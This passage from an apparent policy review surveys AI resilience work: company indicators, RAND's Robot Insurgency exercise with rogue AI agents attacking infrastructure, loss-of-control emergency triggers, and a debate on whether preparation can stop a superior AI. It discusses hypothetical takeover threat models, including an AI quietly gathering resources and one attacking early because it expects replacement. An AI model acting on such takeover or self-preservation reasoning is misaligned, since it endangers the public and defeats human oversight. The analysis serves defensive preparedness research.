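A category for loss of control was considered for the framework but left out because the existing definitions seemed too undeveloped to measure a society against. The framework therefore covers misuse, where generic measures already have the most support.

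A year later, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for companies that deploy AI agents. Four of its 16 indicators cover vulnerability, including how widely a company's agents are used and how much they may do without approval. Four cover coping, including whether someone can halt an agent quickly and whether the company repairs the harm from its errors. The other eight cover adaptation, including whether the company publishes incidents and pays outsiders to find flaws.

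To try it out, Simons and colleagues searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and kept 142 of them. The documents were most thorough where resilience fits the company's products, such as tools for checking each AI agent's identity. They were weaker on commitments that could cost the company money, including fixed limits on what agents may do, obligations to shut them down in an emergency, and compensation for people the agents harm.

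The keyword counts would have given a different impression. Risk thresholds had the most matching passages of any indicator (25), although firm limits were among the weak points. Error remediation was also near the top, with 15. Companies can write a lot about a subject without promising anything, so a scorecard based on counts would favor long documents.

Simons and colleagues do not claim to have rated Microsoft. They could see only what Microsoft had published, not whether it did what it described. They list two tests that the method still needs. The first is whether different people reading the same documents assign the same indicators, and the second is whether companies that cover more indicators have fewer or less severe incidents. Until someone runs the second test, a high score indicates good disclosure but not necessarily greater safety.

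### An attack with no known author

RAND has come closest to rehearsing an AI catastrophe. In its "Day After" exercises, participants play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average run had about 13 players.

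*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, the most relevant scenario here. RAND ran it four times in 2025 with a total of 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. Participants did not have to prepare.

In the first half, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

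The first half works as a test of cause-independent response, because participants had to act without knowing the cause. They found this very difficult. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks, and preparing to fight China would make that help very hard to get.

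Participants identified some actions worth taking whoever was behind the attack, which they called "no-regret" responses: strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These actions responded to what the attack was doing, but decisions about whom to threaten and whom to trust depended on its cause. Generic preparation can therefore keep services such as water running during an investigation, but leaders would still need to know the cause to decide whether to mobilise.

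Even the actions on the no-regret list required abilities that participants doubted the government had. Participants did not know which connected systems were most at risk, whether officials could shut down only those, or what side effects a shutdown would have. Many of the systems would belong to private companies, some of them foreign.

In the second half, every group wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that rogue AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would use to organise a response, so it wanted a separate, trusted means of communication. A shortwave radio network, which other researchers have proposed for a long power outage, would serve this purpose too.

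Some of the participants' ideas for attacking the rogue agents would have undermined their own backups. Suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which could destroy the electronics that hospitals and water companies need, along with the computers running the agents. A government that kept this option open would need far more stored food and spare equipment.

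The exercises are limited evidence. The scenario assumed that the agents had already spread everywhere, so the exercises cannot show how likely that is. The organisers also set out to learn which capabilities people wished they had, so participants would naturally list some. No run compared a group that had backups with one that did not. Smith and colleagues suggest that future participants could be given some of the capabilities people wished for, such as fast attribution or better-protected infrastructure, which would at least show whether they change people's decisions.

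In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI and the government's Privy Council Office held a similar event, a full-day exercise that led to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. The organisers call their findings preliminary but recommend that governments start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

### When does an AI incident become an emergency?

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no shared framework for analysing incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of these incidents and criteria for detecting them, and that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

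Without a threshold, officials would spend the first hours or days arguing about whether the event counted. In the delay formula, that time adds to the delay just as slow detection does. A government could avoid some of the argument by using symptoms as the trigger, as nuclear power does, so that officials wouldn't need to agree on what loss of control of an AI means. For example, it could declare an emergency whenever several utilities lost control of their equipment within an hour, whether or not anyone suspected AI.

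Symptoms of this kind appear late, however. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. A trigger based on symptoms would therefore be most useful for failures and clumsy attacks. Governments would still need warning signs specific to AI to detect a system that prepared quietly.

### Could responders work without AI?

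People who respond to emergencies may be unable to do their jobs if those jobs have come to depend on AI, but emergency plans usually assume that they can. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing power grids, transport and communications in the United States. They expect it to displace human workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse a mistake.

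Suppose AI lets 10 people run a service that used to need 50. If the AI fails on an ordinary day, those 10 can do about a fifth of the work by hand. If it fails during a crisis that has tripled the workload, they can do only about 7%. The company could keep a list of former staff to call back, but it would also have to decide in advance which 7% of the work matters most.

People may also lose the skills needed to run equipment without AI. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept a system's output too readily. Someone who has supervised an AI system for five years may know less about running the equipment than someone who ran it themselves for one year. Airlines have faced a milder version of this problem with autopilots, and their pilots still practise flying by hand.

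Pendleton and colleagues also point out that the dependence is mutual, since AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. In a large blackout, grid operators might need a remote AI service to plan the restart when the data centre or the network connecting it had lost power, and neither could recover without the other. Data centres have their own generators, so the danger grows with the length of the outage. Operators could avoid this problem by keeping a smaller AI system on their own premises with its own power supply, much as a grid keeps black-start stations.

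A local copy does not help if AI itself is the suspected cause. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, at least some participants argued that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably require AI-enabled defences, and they wanted plans for developing these quickly. Defenders would need to know that these systems were not compromised, but would have little means of checking. Many participants also noted that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government would depend on those companies' staff as well as their software.

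It's unclear how far this dependence has gone. In their earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, AI adoption lags decades behind invention, largely because of safety concerns. Pendleton and colleagues describe much faster adoption in December 2026. The two accounts cover different fields and times, so both could be accurate. Operators could find out how much their own organisations depend on AI by switching off their AI tools for a shift, in a drill with safeguards, and recording what stopped working. The RAND exercises could not show this because participants only discussed the response.

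### A policy for people who disagree

Several recent proposals treat resilience as the right choice for a government that doesn't know whom to believe about AI. In *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, which RAND (2026) published in March, Ramzanali and Sitaraman note that leading experts disagree strongly about the speed of progress, the risks and the right policies. They conclude that resilience, in the broad sense, should be the central goal of public policy on AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. They say their strategy is meant neither to win the race to advanced AI nor to slow it down.

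In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reach a similar conclusion from a more sceptical starting point, calling societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

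Fist and Khan apply a stricter test and look for measures that would be worthwhile even if the feared risk turned out to be small. Suppose that offline backups cost a group of utilities $10 million a year and reduce their losses from ordinary cyberattacks by $8 million a year. If the backups would also prevent $1 billion of damage in an AI catastrophe, they are worth buying if the chance of that catastrophe is above 0.2% a year. Without the savings from ordinary cyberattacks, the chance would have to be above 1% a year. People whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of five could therefore still agree to buy the backups.

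Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience is a competitive advantage even without a catastrophe. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life, because AI agents act quickly inside systems that are already complicated and tightly connected. The success of a company or country would then depend on its benefits from AI minus its losses from accidents, so a slower competitor with smaller losses could eventually overtake the leader.

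Jackson illustrates this with a competitor whose accident costs are 5% lower. The table applies the same 5% to invented figures, in which both sides gain 100 a year from AI and the follower starts two years late.

| Leader's accident costs per year | Leader's net benefit per year | Follower's net benefit per year | When the follower overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 162 years |
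| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 6 years |
| 103 | −3 | 2.15 | Ahead from the start |

Resilience is a powerful competitive advantage only when accidents cost nearly as much as AI brings in, or more. If the costs stay low, it hardly affects the competition. Jackson expects resilience to matter more as the risk grows, and thinks the modest accidents seen so far resemble the mildest of the paper's four futures. A government confident of a mild future would therefore need another reason to invest in resilience.

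These proposals share a weakness, which is that the measures easiest to agree on are those with everyday uses. Offline backups, spare hospital capacity and disease surveillance all pass Fist and Khan's test, but they mainly help against misuse and infrastructure failure. A hidden refuge or a communication network that no AI system can reach would likely fail the test because it has few everyday uses. A government that bought only what everyone could agree on would therefore be poorly prepared for an AI system that acted against people.

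### Can preparation stop a much more capable opponent?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that no preparation would save people from an AI far more intelligent than they are, because it would defeat them by means they could not foresee. They compare this to a chess game between an amateur and a strong program, in which anyone can predict that the program will win even though nobody can predict its moves. They therefore want governments to stop the development of such systems.

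The argument is a challenge to the central idea of cause-independence, because generic measures are supposed to help against surprises, and a capable opponent would look for one they do not cover.

Defenders of resilience can reply that preparations raise the capability an attacker needs. Chess players normally start with the same pieces, but even the best program loses if it starts with too few. An AI system also needs resources, such as computers, electricity, money and control over machines. Manual controls, divided networks and protected laboratories would make these harder to obtain. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a patient system would gather what it needed before showing any hostility.

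Some simple arithmetic helps to show what the reply is worth. Suppose a system's capability doubles at regular intervals, and preparations multiply the capability it needs by *k*. They then delay the point at which it could succeed by

doubling time × log₂ *k*.

Making an attack eight times harder delays it by three doublings of the system's capability. That is 18 months if capability doubles every six months, but only three weeks if it doubles every week. No one can put real values into the formula because there is no agreed scale for capability, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out about a similar formula of their own. Even without real values, the formula shows that Yudkowsky and Soares are right that preparations of a fixed strength only delay a system that keeps improving.

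A delay could still prevent a catastrophe. An AI system that expects its developers to replace it soon may act before it is strong enough to be sure of winning. Preparations make such an early attempt more likely to fail, and a failed attempt would warn everyone else. If the system waits instead, people have more time to discover the problem or build safer systems.

The two sides therefore disagree on several factual questions. One is how quickly AI systems would go from dangerous to unstoppable, because preparations help only in between. The others are how far intelligence can make up for a lack of physical resources, whether weaker systems would make failed attempts first, and whether governments would act on that warning.

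They also disagree about the burden of proof. Sienicki and Sienicki think an argument for extinction should explain each step, including why intervention would fail and why scattered groups of survivors could not adapt. They say evidence for one step doesn't establish the others. The chess comparison is meant to make such explanations unnecessary. It is convincing if the gap in ability is as large as the one between a chess program and an amateur, but it cannot show that the gap will be that large when a conflict begins.

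RAND's exercise provides limited evidence that people might not use extra time well. In the scenario, a week passed between the first attack and the news that AI agents were responsible. In every run, participants then wanted to strike back at the agents but were unsure how.
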